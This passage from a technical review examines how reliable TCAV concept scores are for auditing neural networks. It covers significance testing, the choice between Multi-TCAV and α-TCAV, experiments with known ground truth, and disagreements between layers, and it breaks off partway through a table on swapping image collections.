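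The two null hypotheses are nearly the same when random vectors average close to 0.5, and *Explaining Explainability* reports that they often do. As with relative CAVs, swapping the two sets turns a score of 0.7 into 0.3, so the scores average 0.5 if both orders are equally likely. The tests can disagree when the random average moves away from 0.5. If 20% of the class inputs have a sensitivity of exactly zero, for example, random vectors average 0.4, because a zero does not count as positive. A concept that also averages 0.4 then differs significantly from 0.5 but not from the random vectors. The opposite can happen if the analyst has only a few random sets and one unusual set takes the concept's place in many of the pairs. Random vectors might then average 0.6, and a concept that averages 0.5 would differ from them but not from 0.5.

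A more serious weakness of both tests is that a meaningless concept can come out as significant. Suppose someone mistakenly labels 50 random photos as a concept, and the analyst uses those same 50 photos in every run, redrawing only the comparison photos. Whatever the 50 photos happen to have in common tilts every vector the same way, so the scores may cluster around 0.65 consistently enough to pass both tests.

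*Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) reports that the t-test had a false positive rate of 100% on the concepts it considered, because the test underestimates how much the scores of meaningless vectors vary. It proposes a permutation test, which shuffles the labels between examples, fits a vector to each shuffled set and compares the real result with the spread of results from the shuffled sets. The null hypothesis is that the labels are unrelated to the activations. The permutation test had a false positive rate of 0%, but both tests' rates could differ on other concepts.

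The table applies all three tests to one made-up case. A concept's 30 scores average 0.65 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the scores of 30 random vectors average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2. For the permutation test, shuffled labels are assumed to give roughly normally distributed scores with the same spread as those of the random vectors.

| Test | Null hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|---|
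| t-test against 0.5 | The concept scores average 0.5 | t = 16, significant |
| Welch's t-test against random vectors | Concept and random scores have the same average | t = 4, significant |
| Permutation test | The labels are unrelated to the activations | About 45% of meaningless vectors score at least as far from 0.5, not significant |

None of these tests compares scores from two dates. A concept can pass in spring and fail in autumn even if the two sets of scores hardly differ. An auditor who wants to know whether the score has changed should test the spring scores against the autumn scores. If the auditor collected new concept examples in between, the repeated runs should also redraw the concept examples. Otherwise the test will underestimate how much of the gap chance can explain.

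### One vector or many

To reduce the variation in single scores, Multi-TCAV divides the available examples into s separate sets, fits a vector to each and averages the s scores. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend it to anyone who needs a stable score, because the variance of an average of s independent scores falls as 1/s. In their image experiment, the variance of the average score kept falling as they divided a fixed total of 2,000 comparison images into more sets.

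Schnoor and colleagues argue against dividing the examples. Dividing them leaves fewer examples for each vector, which makes the signs less reliable and pulls the average score towards 0.5. For the input with a true sensitivity of 0.01, if the estimate from all the examples has a standard deviation of 0.01, its sign is positive 84% of the time. If we divide the examples into 100 sets, the estimate from each set has a standard deviation of 0.1, and its sign is positive only 54% of the time. Averaging the score over the 100 vectors reduces its standard deviation from 0.37 to 0.05, but the average is centred on about 0.54, although the input should count as 1 because its true sensitivity is positive. With five sets, the average would be centred on about 0.67.

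The two recommendations conflict because they serve different goals. Wenkmann and Garreau measure only how much a score varies when the measurement is repeated, while Schnoor and colleagues also consider how far it is from the score that a noise-free vector would give. The expected score depends on the number of examples per vector, so two audits of the same model and concept can give different average scores if one uses 50 examples per vector and the other uses 500.

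### Two choices of α

Schnoor and colleagues propose two ways to set α in α-TCAV, which averages Φ(α · S) instead of counting signs. Both use τ, the standard deviation of an input's sensitivity across draws of examples. They estimate τ separately for each input.

The first choice is α = 1/τ. If the measured sensitivity is normally distributed around the true one with standard deviation τ, and every true value was equally plausible beforehand, then Φ(S/τ) is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive. A measured sensitivity of 0.01 counts as 0.54 if τ is 0.1 and as 0.84 if τ is 0.01. In the ordinary score, it counts as 1 in both cases.

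The other choice, α = 1/(τ√(s − 1)), gives the same expected result as Multi-TCAV with s sets, but uses a single vector fitted to all the examples. With s = 5 and τ = 0.01, the same measured sensitivity counts as Φ(0.5) = 0.69. Schnoor and colleagues prove that the variance never exceeds Multi-TCAV's, and for a neutral input it is about a third smaller. Like Multi-TCAV, this choice pulls the score towards 0.5.

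With either choice, a neutral input's contribution keeps varying by chance as N grows, because S and τ shrink together and S/τ varies as much as before. With α = 1/τ, the contribution is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so its variance is 1/12 at any N, compared with 1/4 for the ordinary sign count.

The normal distribution approximates one input's sensitivity over many redraws reasonably well if each draw contains enough examples. It does not describe how sensitivities vary across the inputs of a class, which is why each input needs its own τ. The proofs also assume that τ is known. For the difference of averages, an analyst can estimate τ from a single draw by taking the dot product of the input's gradient with each example's activation. Dividing the variance of these products within each set by the size of the set, then adding the two results, gives an estimate of τ².

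Schnoor and colleagues tested the scores on labelled bird photos, using ten attributes, ten species and three training runs of a network built on ResNet-18. They drew 40, 160 or 400 examples at a time and repeated each draw 250 times. The version of α-TCAV that imitates Multi-TCAV closely matched Multi-TCAV's average and had the lowest variance of the four scores, while the ordinary TCAV score had the highest. Smoothing hardly changed the ranking of the concepts, so an analyst who only needs a ranking gains little from it. The variance of all four scores fell with more examples, though generally more slowly than 1/N. This is further evidence that the variance of the ordinary score need not level off, at least with the difference of averages, the only fitting method they used.

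The same experiment shows that a larger sample does not correct bias from the mix of species in the data. Schnoor and colleagues compared the scores with those from two reference vectors, which were computed from separate data. One used the difference between all birds with an attribute and all birds without it. The other took this difference within each species and averaged the results, so that the mix of species mattered less. The two references often gave considerably different shares of inputs with positive sensitivity. As the number of examples grew, some of the smoothed scores moved slightly further from the species-balanced reference, because the vector was converging on a direction that partly represented species.

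These theoretical and experimental results all describe repeated draws from one fixed source of examples. With more draws, the vector converges on the direction defined by that source. If the auditor takes the autumn examples from a different image collection, that direction can change. The spread between runs on either date does not measure how far it changes.

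## Experiments with a known correct answer

Repeating a measurement shows how much a score varies, but not whether it is correct. Checking that requires knowing which concepts the model uses, and nobody knows this for an ordinary model. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) describes this as the fundamental difficulty in judging whether an explanation matches the model's behaviour. Researchers therefore train models on artificial data, where they control which concepts lead to the right answer, and check whether the score reflects those concepts.

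Agreement with human expectations is a weaker test than agreement with a known correct answer. A high "striped" score for zebras looks right because people recognise zebras by their stripes, but a network might rely on the mane or the grass instead. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists 69 works that compare explanations with human annotations and 50 that use synthetic data. It treats comparison with human annotations as a test of plausibility.

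### Pictures with captions

In a controlled test in the original TCAV paper, Kim and colleagues wrote a caption into each of a set of photos of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. A noise level p determined how reliable the captions were. At p = 0, every photo of a cab had the word "cab" at the bottom. At p = 0.3, each caption had a 30% chance of being replaced by a random word, such as "rabbit". The researchers trained four networks, each on photos with a different noise level, and each network could learn to use the picture, the caption or both.

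To find out whether each network had learned to use the picture or the caption, they measured its accuracy on photos without captions, where a network that relied on captions should do badly. They then fitted a picture vector to each class's photos, and a caption vector to images in which the caption was intact and all other pixels were shuffled.

For cabs, accuracy without captions and the picture's TCAV score were both high in all four networks, even where the captions had been perfectly reliable. For cucumbers, both rose with the noise level. Kim and colleagues conclude that TCAV scores closely match the ground truth, but they do not quantify the agreement, and they discuss only these two classes.

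They rightly call their measure an approximate ground truth. Accuracy without captions shows whether the picture is enough on its own, but a network that uses both could do well without captions and still respond strongly to a caption when there is one. The experiment therefore tests the picture's score better than the caption's. Photos with a wrong caption, such as a cab labelled "cucumber", would test the caption's influence more directly.

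The saliency-map trial, in which fifty online workers were right only 52% of the time, used two of these networks, with p = 0 and p = 1. Each worker did six tasks, one for each combination of three classes and two types of map. In each task, the worker saw four photos with their maps and then gave the two ratings. The two types of map never both conveyed the right concept. For cabs, the workers thought the caption mattered more than the image at p = 0 and saw no clear difference at p = 1, even though the captions at p = 1 were random words that could not have helped the network.

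TCAV gave the right answer for cabs in both networks. But the workers never saw TCAV scores, so the study compares people's reading of a map with a computed number. TCAV also had an easier task, because the researchers had specified which two concepts to compare.

### Red triangles

A harder case is when two concepts tend to occur together. *Explaining Explainability* studies this with Elements, a set of computer-generated images that each contain four objects. In the simple version, an object is red, green or blue, has one of four shapes, and is striped, spotted or solid. An image belongs to a class such as "striped triangles" if it contains at least one such object. The study trained small image networks on three versions of the data and measured the cosine similarity between the CAVs for "red" and "triangle".

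| Version | Which objects can be red | Similarity of the "red" and "triangle" vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any shape | No positive association |
| 2 | Only triangles, which can also be green or blue | Slightly positive |
| 3 | Only triangles, and every triangle is red | Almost as high as between two "red" vectors |

Under the study's formal definition, the "red" vector is entangled with "triangle" if the activations of all triangle images lie further along it than those of all comparison images.

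In version 1, only "striped" and "triangle" had high TCAV scores for the class "striped triangles" in several layers. In version 2, "red" scored high as well, although the class is defined only by stripes and shape. According to the study, the network does not use red, since it correctly classified all 2,374 of the 5,000 test images that contained a striped triangle. The high score for "red" would then come from the overlap between the vectors.

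The perfect result shows that the network does not need red, since it also recognises green and blue striped triangles, but red could still affect its output. In version 2, a striped red object is always a triangle, so red is a reliable clue. Suppose a network adds 10 to the logit for a striped triangle, adds another 2 if the triangle is red, and subtracts 5 from the total. The logit is 5 for a blue striped triangle, 7 for a red one and −5 if there is no striped triangle. If a positive logit means "yes", this network makes no mistakes, yet it uses red, so a high score for "red" would be correct.

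Training might well produce such a network, because colour is easier to detect than shape. In an early layer of the networks trained on Elements, classifiers detected colours easily but did worse on shapes. A direct test would be to recolour a striped triangle from blue to red and compare the logits. Both images are possible in version 2, so both would resemble the training data. If the logit stayed the same, the high score would have to come from the vector.

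The concept examples probably contribute to the overlap too. The study describes the examples of "red" as images of four red objects with shapes and textures from the dataset. In version 2, all of those objects would be triangles, so the "red" vector would partly represent triangles even if the network encoded the two concepts separately. Both the model and the examples therefore changed between the versions. Running the red objects from version 1 through the network from version 2 would help to separate their effects.

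Concepts that exclude each other are also linked. The vectors for "red", "green" and "blue" had negative similarities, so a step towards red is also a step away from green and blue. A network might therefore get a positive score for "red" because it responds negatively to blue. The effect was weaker in the standard version of Elements, which has six colours, and will probably be less clear-cut in natural photos, according to the study.

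Researchers have since used Elements to test other methods that use concept directions. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) examines systems that convert a network's activations into scores for named concepts and then classify the input from those scores. It finds that high accuracy on the final task does not show that the scores represent the concepts they are named after.

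### Where the concept appears in the image

A convolutional network, the kind used for Elements, keeps separate numbers for different positions in the image. Flattening this grid of numbers into one list leaves them separate, so a CAV can represent "stripes on the left" instead of stripes in general. To check for this, *Explaining Explainability* reshapes the CAV into a grid and calculates the length of each position's part. A position with a length near zero contributes almost nothing to the conceptual sensitivity.

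When stripes could appear anywhere in the example images, these lengths were about equal across the image when averaged over many vectors. Each individual vector had its own pattern, which depended on the random comparison images. When the stripes appeared only on the left, the lengths were larger on the left.

The study then trained a network with classes that depend on position, such as "striped triangles on the left". For this class, vectors for stripes and triangles on the left scored high. Vectors for the same concepts on the right often did not differ significantly from random vectors. These scores are correct, because the class depends on where the object is. They also show how an auditor could go wrong by replacing centred portraits with photos of people at the edge of the frame, since the vector might change even if the people were the same.

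The scores from a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, also depended on position, but much less. The disagreements the study found between layers of one network are a separate problem.

### Correlated noise and the direction of the vector

Pahde and colleagues tested whether the vector itself points in the right direction. Noise that neurons share can tilt a classifier's vector away from the concept's true direction, and a small example shows by how much. Suppose a concept raises neuron 1's activation by 1 and does not affect neuron 2, so its true direction is (1, 0). Each neuron has independent noise with variance 0.25. Something unrelated to the concept, such as brightness, also raises and lowers both activations together, adding a variance of 0.5 to each.

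A classifier with weights (1, w) computes a1 + w·a2. On average, this sum is 1 higher for concept examples than for comparison examples, whatever w is. The variance within each set does depend on w:

variance = 0.25 × (1 + w²) + 0.5 × (1 + w)²

The variance is 0.75 at w = 0 and reaches its minimum of 0.42 at w = −0.67, because the negative weight cancels part of the shared noise. With many examples, logistic regression therefore gives the direction (1, −0.67), which is 34 degrees away from the concept's direction. PatternCAV, the difference of averages, approaches (1, 0).

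The tilt can make a model appear sensitive to a concept that does not affect its output. If the logit rises with neuron 2 and does not depend on neuron 1, the concept has no effect on the logit, but a step along (1, −0.67) lowers it for every input. Pahde and colleagues simulated a model whose output did not respond to the concept. The sensitivity along an SVM's vector changed as they rotated the direction of the shared noise, while PatternCAV gave zero sensitivity throughout.

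The experiments on real networks used pairs of images made with and without a concept, and treated the difference in activation within each pair as the true direction. The concepts were a timestamp on skin photos, extra brightness in hand X-rays and body parts of cartoon birds. In every convolutional layer of VGG16, an older image network, PatternCAV was closer to this direction than the SVM vector was, although the SVM was better at separating images with the concept from images without it.

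This yardstick favours PatternCAV, because the average difference within pairs equals the difference between the two averages, which is how PatternCAV is computed. It is still sensible, since it measures how the activation changes when someone adds the concept to an image, but tests of the model's behaviour give more independent evidence.

One such test used cartoon birds from the FunnyBirds dataset. Each of ten classes had one defining part, such as a particular wing or beak, and the other parts were random, so an accurate network had to use the defining part. Pahde and colleagues measured how far the TCAV score was from 0.5. The maximum possible distance was also 0.5. In VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, PatternCAV reached this maximum, but the four kinds of classifier they tried did not. In ResNet18, every method reached it.

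The ResNet18 result may mean little. The test used the last convolutional layer, which *Explaining Explainability* excludes from its analysis of a larger ResNet because every vector there scores exactly 0 or 1. If the same is true of ResNet18, even a meaningless vector would be at the maximum distance from 0.5. The measure also gives the maximum value to a score of 0, which indicates an effect with the wrong sign if the part raises the logit of its class.

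In another experiment, Pahde and colleagues used the vectors to remove a bias. They had added timestamps to 1% of the melanoma photos in the skin dataset, which encouraged the networks to treat a timestamp as a sign of melanoma. They then trained the networks further with a penalty on sensitivity along the timestamp vector. If the vector is accurate, this training should stop the networks from responding to timestamps. The first column of results gives the share of the network's output that an attribution method traces to the timestamp's pixels.

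| Vector used for the correction | VGG16: share traced to the timestamp | ResNet18: accuracy with timestamps on all photos | ResNet18: accuracy without timestamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| SVM | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| PatternCAV | 0.26 | 0.73 | 0.76 |

PatternCAV removed more of the bias, though it somewhat lowered ResNet18's accuracy on clean photos. But when the bias was extra brightness in X-rays, ResNet18 was more accurate on the altered images after correction with an SVM vector (0.73) than with PatternCAV (0.67). These tests give good reason to prefer the difference of averages for measuring sensitivity, but they do not show that it finds the right direction in every network.

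### Networks trained to detect one clinical feature

In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) tested TCAV on clinical features, which are more complex than timestamps and coloured triangles. They trained networks to detect a single feature in skin photos, such as a pigment network (a mesh of brown lines), and checked whether TCAV identified that feature.

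A separate model estimated how strongly each photo showed seven features that dermatologists look for. Rahman and colleagues then paired photos that differed strongly in one feature and hardly at all in the other six. For each of four features, they trained three ResNet-50s and one vision transformer. TCAV passed for a network if, in at least six of eight settings, the right feature had the highest average score and that score differed significantly from the average for random vectors.

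TCAV passed for 11 of the 16 networks. It failed for all four vision transformers and for one ResNet-50. Captum's version of TCAV, with its default settings, failed for all three networks tested, and almost 96% of its scores were exactly 0 or 1. An alternative audit, which uses an image generator to strengthen one feature in a picture and measures the change in the logit, passed for all 16 networks. However, strengthening one feature often changed others too.

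An earlier version of the experiment shows how TCAV can give the expected answer for the wrong reason. Rahman and colleagues trained a network to separate photos with high and low estimates for "blue-whitish veil", a hazy blue area over a mole. Nearly all the estimates were close to zero, so the two groups hardly differed in veil. They differed much more in visible blood vessels. TCAV still ranked veil as the most important feature, because the examples for its vector came from the same estimates and had the same bias. In the image-generator audit, the network responded much more to blood vessels than to veil.

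They also trained a network on shuffled melanoma labels, so it had nothing real to learn. Its largest TCAV effect was 83% of the typical largest effect in the real melanoma classifiers, while their rule allowed at most 25%. This can happen because TCAV counts only the signs of the sensitivities. The scores also changed with retraining. When two networks had the same design but different random starting points, the rank correlation between their TCAV results for the concepts averaged only 0.32, where 1 would mean the same order.

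### From planted signals to "gender"

When researchers know the correct result in advance, a test can expose a fault with some certainty. A pass shows that the method works under the conditions of the test, which are usually favourable. In Elements, "red" has an exact definition, and a researcher can turn a red triangle blue without changing its shape. Nobody can change only the gender of a person in a photo. Hair, clothing and setting often differ between photos of women and men, and people disagree about which of these differences belong to the concept. A vector for "gender" may represent any mixture of these differences.

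High accuracy does not rule this out. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes for 148 kinds of object, such as "horse", in ResNet50. For each object, they then trained a second probe whose concept examples were photos that did not contain the object but that the first probe had wrongly accepted. The second probes still detected the real objects with 74% accuracy on average, compared with 81% for the first probes and 50% for guessing. The average cosine similarity between the two probes' vectors for an object was 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the vectors for "sink" and "toilet".

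Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that ordinary probes rely heavily on features that merely accompany the object. But some of the similarity is built in, because the first probe selected the examples for the second. The accuracy figure should still make an auditor cautious, since a vector can detect women in photos fairly well even if no photo of a woman was used to build it.

Careful matching can also make a test too easy. In the skin study, a simple regression of each network's logit on the estimated features identified the right feature for all 16 networks. Rahman and colleagues point out that matching removes most of the correlation between features, and that this correlation is the main reason such a regression goes wrong on ordinary data. Photos of men and women have many correlated features, so passing a test on matched data doesn't show that a method can handle correlation, the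 hardest part of the problem.

Kim and colleagues report that "female" is highly relevant to the class "apron" in a widely used image network, but that network has no planted rule to check the score against. An auditor could train a second network to depend on gender and see whether the same vector detects it. But if the labels for that network and the examples for the vector both follow hair length, the test would still succeed, as it did for the blue-whitish veil. To rule this out, the auditor would need gender labels from an independent source, and photos of women and men with similar hair, clothes and settings.

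## Comparing scores across layers

An auditor who tests a hiring model for the concept "female" has to choose a layer, and the choice can change the TCAV score. Each layer has its own activations and therefore its own concept vector, so the same model and examples give a separate score for each layer.

### How to read a table of scores by layer

The table shows made-up results for the concept "female" in a hiring model with five layers. Each score is an average over 30 draws of comparison examples, and random vectors average about 0.5 in every layer.

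| Layer | Classifier accuracy on held-out examples | Average TCAV score | Significantly different from random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.68 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.51 | No |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.72 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.35 | Yes |
| 5 (last before the logits) | 0.95 | 0.10 | Yes |

The accuracy column is best read first because it shows whether the layer encodes the concept in a form that a flat boundary can separate. In layer 1, the classifier does little better than guessing, so the score of 0.68 is not meaningful even though it passed the significance test.

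High classifier accuracy does not predict the score, because a layer can encode a concept that the later layers do not use. In layer 2, a classifier can detect the concept, but there is no evidence that a step along the vector tends to raise or lower the output. Layers 3 and 4 encode the concept about equally well, but the step raises the output for most applicants in layer 3 and lowers it for most in layer 4.

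In layer 5, the last before the logits, each vector scores either 0 or 1. The average of 0.10 is therefore the share of vectors that scored 1 (3 of 30), not a share of applicants.

Kim and colleagues interpret scores near the output as showing a more direct influence on the prediction. In GoogLeNet, the texture "striped" influenced the zebra scores in earlier layers, while the signal for a race concept in another class grew stronger towards the output. But a rise in the score from 0.6 to 0.9 does not show that the concept's influence has grown. The score counts how many inputs have a positive sensitivity to the concept, regardless of how large that sensitivity is, and the gradients of different inputs can become more alike as fewer layers remain.

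### Where concepts become readable

The original TCAV paper also used classifier accuracy to estimate where a network learns each concept. Kim and colleagues found that accuracy for simple concepts such as colours was high throughout the network. For more abstract concepts, such as objects and people, it was higher in later layers.

Rising accuracy across layers means that the network has rearranged the information about objects into a form that a linear classifier can use. The early layers already contain that information, because each layer computes its activation from the one before and can't add anything new about the photo.

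Accuracy can also fall with depth. Schmalwasser and colleagues trained a ResNet50 from scratch, fitted vectors for a collection of textures after every pass through the training data, and ranked the textures by how well the classifiers detected them across all of training. "Wave" ranked first at the end of the first block, second after the second and 32nd after the fourth and last. "Lined" stayed near the top in all four. *Explaining Explainability* examines a melanoma classifier in which the concept vectors for dark borders and dark corners, which are features of the photo and not of the skin, were less accurate in later layers. The study's explanation is that these features depend on position, which the vectors from later layers captured less sharply.

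An auditor who looks only at late layers, reasoning that they hold the more complex concepts, could therefore get a poor vector for this kind of camera artefact.

### When two layers' vectors have the same effect

The scores for layers 3 and 4 in the made-up table contradict each other only if the two layers' vectors represent the same change. *Explaining Explainability* calls this property layer consistency. Suppose we add the earlier layer's vector to that layer's activation and let the network compute the later activation. Or suppose we leave the earlier activation unchanged and add the later layer's vector directly to the later activation. The two vectors are consistent if both methods give the same later activation for every input.

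The study proves that this is possible only if the function f, which turns an earlier activation a into the later one, has the form

f(a) = g(a) + M·a + b

The part M·a + b is linear, where M is a table of weights and b is a list of constants. The function g is periodic, so it returns to the same value whenever a moves by the earlier layer's vector.

The proof starts from the fact that, for consistent vectors, a step along the earlier vector changes the later activation by the same amount wherever the step begins. The slope of f must therefore be the same before and after each such step, which makes f the sum of a repeating function and a linear one. For example, if each layer had only one number, f could be f(a) = 2a + sin(2πa). A step of 1 always adds 2 because the sine term returns to the same value, but the amount that a step of 0.5 adds depends on where it starts.

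Real networks are unlikely to meet this condition. Many use an operation called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones as they are. A step that adds 1 to a number raises the result after ReLU by 1 if the number was 2, but leaves the result at zero if the number was −2. No single vector in the later layer can reproduce both effects.

The study also measured the mismatch between "striped" vectors from different layers of a ResNet-50. It was smaller than the mismatch for vectors fitted to random images, so the layers have something in common. But the mismatch did not disappear even when the researchers adjusted the later layer's vector to minimise it.

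This definition is stricter than necessary for TCAV. It requires an identical change for every input, but the score uses only the sign of each sensitivity, so two layers that do not meet the definition can still give the same score.

The chain rule helps explain why the signs can differ between layers. For any one input, the sensitivity along the earlier layer's vector equals the sensitivity along the change that vector produces in the later layer. Suppose a small step along the earlier vector moves two neurons in the later layer in the direction (1, 2), the later layer's vector is (1, 0), and the gradient there is (−1, 1). The sensitivity is −1 + 2 = 1 for the earlier vector and −1 for the later one, because the two vectors describe different changes to the later layer.

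### How often the scores disagree

To see how much this matters in practice, *Explaining Explainability* counts how many layers fall on each side of the average score for random vectors, using only significant scores:

agreement = |2 × (share of layers above the random average) − 1|

Agreement is 1 if all layers point the same way and 0 if they split evenly. With eight layers, a split of six to two gives 0.5.

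The study calculated this for a small network trained on Elements, the computer-generated images with planted rules, and for eight late layers of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photos.

| | Elements | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations of class and concept | 690 | 96 |
| Mean agreement | 0.841 | 0.868 |
| Complete disagreement (agreement of 0) | 5.5% | 2.1% |
| Agreement of 0.5 or less | 23% | 14% |

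If the direction in each of eight layers were an independent coin flip, mean agreement would be about 0.27, and 27% of combinations would split evenly. The layers clearly agree much more than that. But they are not independent, because each layer builds on the one before and all the vectors come from the same concept examples. Agreement among eight layers is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among eight separate studies. The study also concentrated on vectors with at least 90% accuracy, so layers may disagree more often on concepts that are harder to detect.

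One contradiction concerns the concept "cross" and the class "solid red squares" in Elements. The TCAV score in the network's fourth layer suggested that crosses make the class more likely, while the score in the fifth suggested that they make it less likely. Shape classifiers had more than 93% accuracy in every layer the study used, so neither result could be discarded for low accuracy.

Because we know the rule for this class, we can say which result is more plausible. A cross takes up one of the image's four places without being a solid red square, so it should lower the logit or leave it unchanged, as in the fifth layer. An auditor testing a real model has no known rule to check the scores against.

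The study tested the melanoma classifier for sensitivity to the concept "ruler", because doctors often place a ruler next to a mole before photographing it and a model might come to associate rulers with cancer. The scores at one layer suggested that a ruler makes a melanoma prediction more likely, and the scores at a later layer suggested the opposite, although the accuracy of the two layers' vectors differed by less than 1%. The study includes no conclusion about rulers. One reason to give the later layer less weight is that it is the network's last convolutional block, where each vector's score is exactly 0 or 1.

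Scores can agree across layers and still be wrong. In the same classifier, the scores for many of the clinical concepts were consistent from layer to layer, but the study rejects these scores because some of the vectors had low accuracy and the others did not seem to represent the concepts they were named after. A fault in the concept examples affects every layer, so it can produce the same wrong result in all of them.

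### Two readings of a contradiction

The first possible reading is that the layers hold different versions of the concept. *Explaining Explainability* favours this reading but presents it as speculation. Its evidence comes from images generated to match each vector as closely as possible. For "car", the images from early layers of a ResNet-50 contained many box-like shapes and nothing recognisable as a car, while those from later layers contained whole sections of cars. If an early "car" vector mostly represents boxes, a positive score in that layer and a negative score in a later one can both be correct, because a class can respond positively to boxes and negatively to cars.

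The second reading is that one of the vectors represents the concept poorly. It may reflect noise, or a feature that accompanies the concept in the examples. Experiments by Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues showed that this can happen even when accuracy is high.

Several checks would help to tell the two apart:

- **Refit the vectors.** The auditor can fit both again with new concept examples and with another method, such as the difference of averages instead of an SVM. If the sign changes in one layer and not in the other, the first layer's vector is the likelier culprit. If both signs hold, the layers may really contain different versions, but the old and new examples could also share a bias.
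- **Follow the earlier vector forward.** The auditor can take a small step along it, let the network compute the later layer and compare the resulting change with that layer's vectors for other concepts. If the "cross" vector from the fourth layer produces a change in the fifth that resembles the "red" vector, it represents more than crosses.
- **Change the input.** In Elements, a researcher could replace a triangle with a cross, leave the other three objects as they are and record both the change in activation at each layer and the change in the logit. A good vector should point roughly in the direction of the activation change, and the logit shows how the model responds to the concept itself.

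The last check is the most informative, but it requires pairs of inputs that differ only in the concept. Such pairs are easy to make for crosses, possible for rulers and very hard for gender.

### Where concepts form in language models

*The Concept Allocation Zone* (Henry, 2026) tracks seven concepts, including negation, sentiment and credibility, through the layers of 35 language models. Henry uses 250 pairs of contrasting texts for each concept and, at every layer, divides the distance between the two groups' average activations by the spread within the groups. A high value means the layer separates the two kinds of text well. The study measures only encoding and does not compute TCAV scores.

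Henry finds that separation often has several peaks across layers, with an average of 2.2 regions per concept and model, although interpretability researchers often look for the one layer where it is highest. In the 48-layer GPT-2-XL, credibility had a modest peak at layer 9 and its main peak at layer 45, while negation had its main peak at layer 13.

The vectors at a shallow and a deep peak for the same concept were only weakly similar. Their average cosine similarity ranged from 0.12 to 0.41 across concepts, compared with about 0.02 for random directions. The vectors can be compared this way because each layer of such a model adds to one running list of numbers, so they all have the same length and format. The low similarity fits the first reading, that the layers hold different versions of the concept, but doesn't prove it, because the layers in between could turn one direction into the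 other. Some of the averages also come from as few as four models.

Henry suggested that the shallow version might depend on individual words and the deep one on meaning in context. If so, the shallow vectors should lie closer to the model's own vectors for related words, such as "reliable" for credibility. They did not, so it remains unclear how the two versions differ.

The study also suggests that the layer where a concept is easiest to read is not necessarily the one where it has the most influence. Henry had predicted that removing a concept would work best in the middle of the region where it forms, but follow-up experiments contradicted this. In older models such as GPT-2, removal suppressed the concept about equally well at many depths, and removal in late layers did the least damage to other abilities. These figures are provisional because the study is a preprint by one independent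 researcher, and its second version retracts several claims from the first.

### Choosing the layers in advance

When scores differ between layers, an analyst can look at all of them and report only the one that gives the desired answer. The hiring model's developer could accurately report the layer 2 result from the made-up table and write that the test found no significant sensitivity to "female". A critic could just as accurately report layer 3, and an applicant's lawyer could report layer 4.

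For the class "ladybug" in GoogLeNet, Schmalwasser and colleagues found that "polka-dotted" was the most important concept in earlier layers, as one would expect. In later layers "striped" was also important, which they suggest is due to blades of grass in the photos. An analyst who in good faith stops at an earlier layer because the result makes sense would miss this sign that the model may respond to the background.

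Testing many layers also produces more false positives. With a significance threshold of 0.05 and ten independent layers, the chance that at least one passes by luck is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Real layers are correlated, which lowers the figure, but Kim and colleagues correct only for two hypotheses, not for the number of layers.

Before computing any scores, an auditor should specify the layers, the fitting method, the minimum accuracy and what they will conclude if the layers disagree. They should then report the results for all the chosen layers, including those that aren't significant. A minimum accuracy is a fair way to exclude layers because it doesn't depend on the model's output and so can't favour a particular answer. *Explaining Explainability* recommends testing several layers instead of one, and its own choices can serve as an example: layers near the end of the network, vectors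 with at least 90% accuracy, and no layer after which the rest of the network is purely linear. For features that depend on position, an auditor should add some earlier layers. Computing time used to be a good reason to test only a few layers, but it matters much less with a fast fitting method such as FastCAV.

A plan for comparing layers should specify how to measure a concept's depth, because that choice can change the result even when the prediction is fixed in advance. Henry published his predictions before running the full analysis, including that concepts would form in a similar order in different models. The first version of the paper reported strong support, with a median rank correlation of 0.47 between each model's order and the average order. In the second version, the median is 0.05 if a concept's depth is that of its highest-scoring region, and 0.43 if it is that of the region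 with the tallest peak. Both rules are reasonable, and Henry reports both results, with the less favourable one as the main finding.

The same result matters to an auditor who compares two models with different designs. If the new version of a model has the same architecture as the old one, the auditor can keep the same layers. But if it has 50 layers instead of 20, none of them corresponds exactly to layer 10 of the old one. Comparing the whole table of scores is safer than choosing the layer at the same relative depth, because a concept may form at a different relative depth in the new model.

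*GCAV* (He, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) proposes avoiding the choice by compressing a concept's vectors from all layers to a common size, combining them into one global vector and translating that vector back into each layer to compute TCAV scores. The scores then vary much less between layers, but the combination step is trained to reduce this variation, with three times as much weight on that goal as on staying close to the original vectors. The agreement is therefore partly built in and isn't evidence that the layers represent the same thing. For "cross" in Elements, such a method might well produce one consistent score and hide the layers' disagreement from the auditor.

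## Experiments that change the concept examples

Changing the examples can change the result even when the model, the layer and the fitting method stay fixed, because the concept vector then depends only on the examples. In the two-neuron example, changing only the comparison set cut the TCAV score from 0.75 to 0.25. Experiments on real models confirm that changing the examples can change the vector a great deal. We know less about the effect on the score, because several of these experiments measured only vectors.

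### One classifier, two image collections

Ramaswamy and colleagues made the largest swap, computing two vectors for each of 32 concepts. Their model, a ResNet18, sorts photos into 365 kinds of scene, such as "bedroom" and "corn field". One vector in each pair came from ADE20k, a collection of 19,733 images labeled with the objects they show, and the other came from Pascal, which has 10,103. For each concept, they trained a logistic regression on 60% of each collection to separate images with the object from images without it, so both the concept examples and the comparison examples changed with the collection.

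The classifiers detected the concepts well in their own collection, but the vectors hardly resembled each other. The table gives six of the 32 concepts and the averages.

| Concept | AUROC, ADE20k | AUROC, Pascal | Cosine similarity of the two vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | 0.966 | 0.930 | 0.267 |
| Person | 0.922 | 0.921 | 0.253 |
| Car | 0.969 | 0.903 | 0.147 |
| Chair | 0.905 | 0.896 | 0.034 |
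| Sofa | 0.959 | 0.912 | −0.009 |
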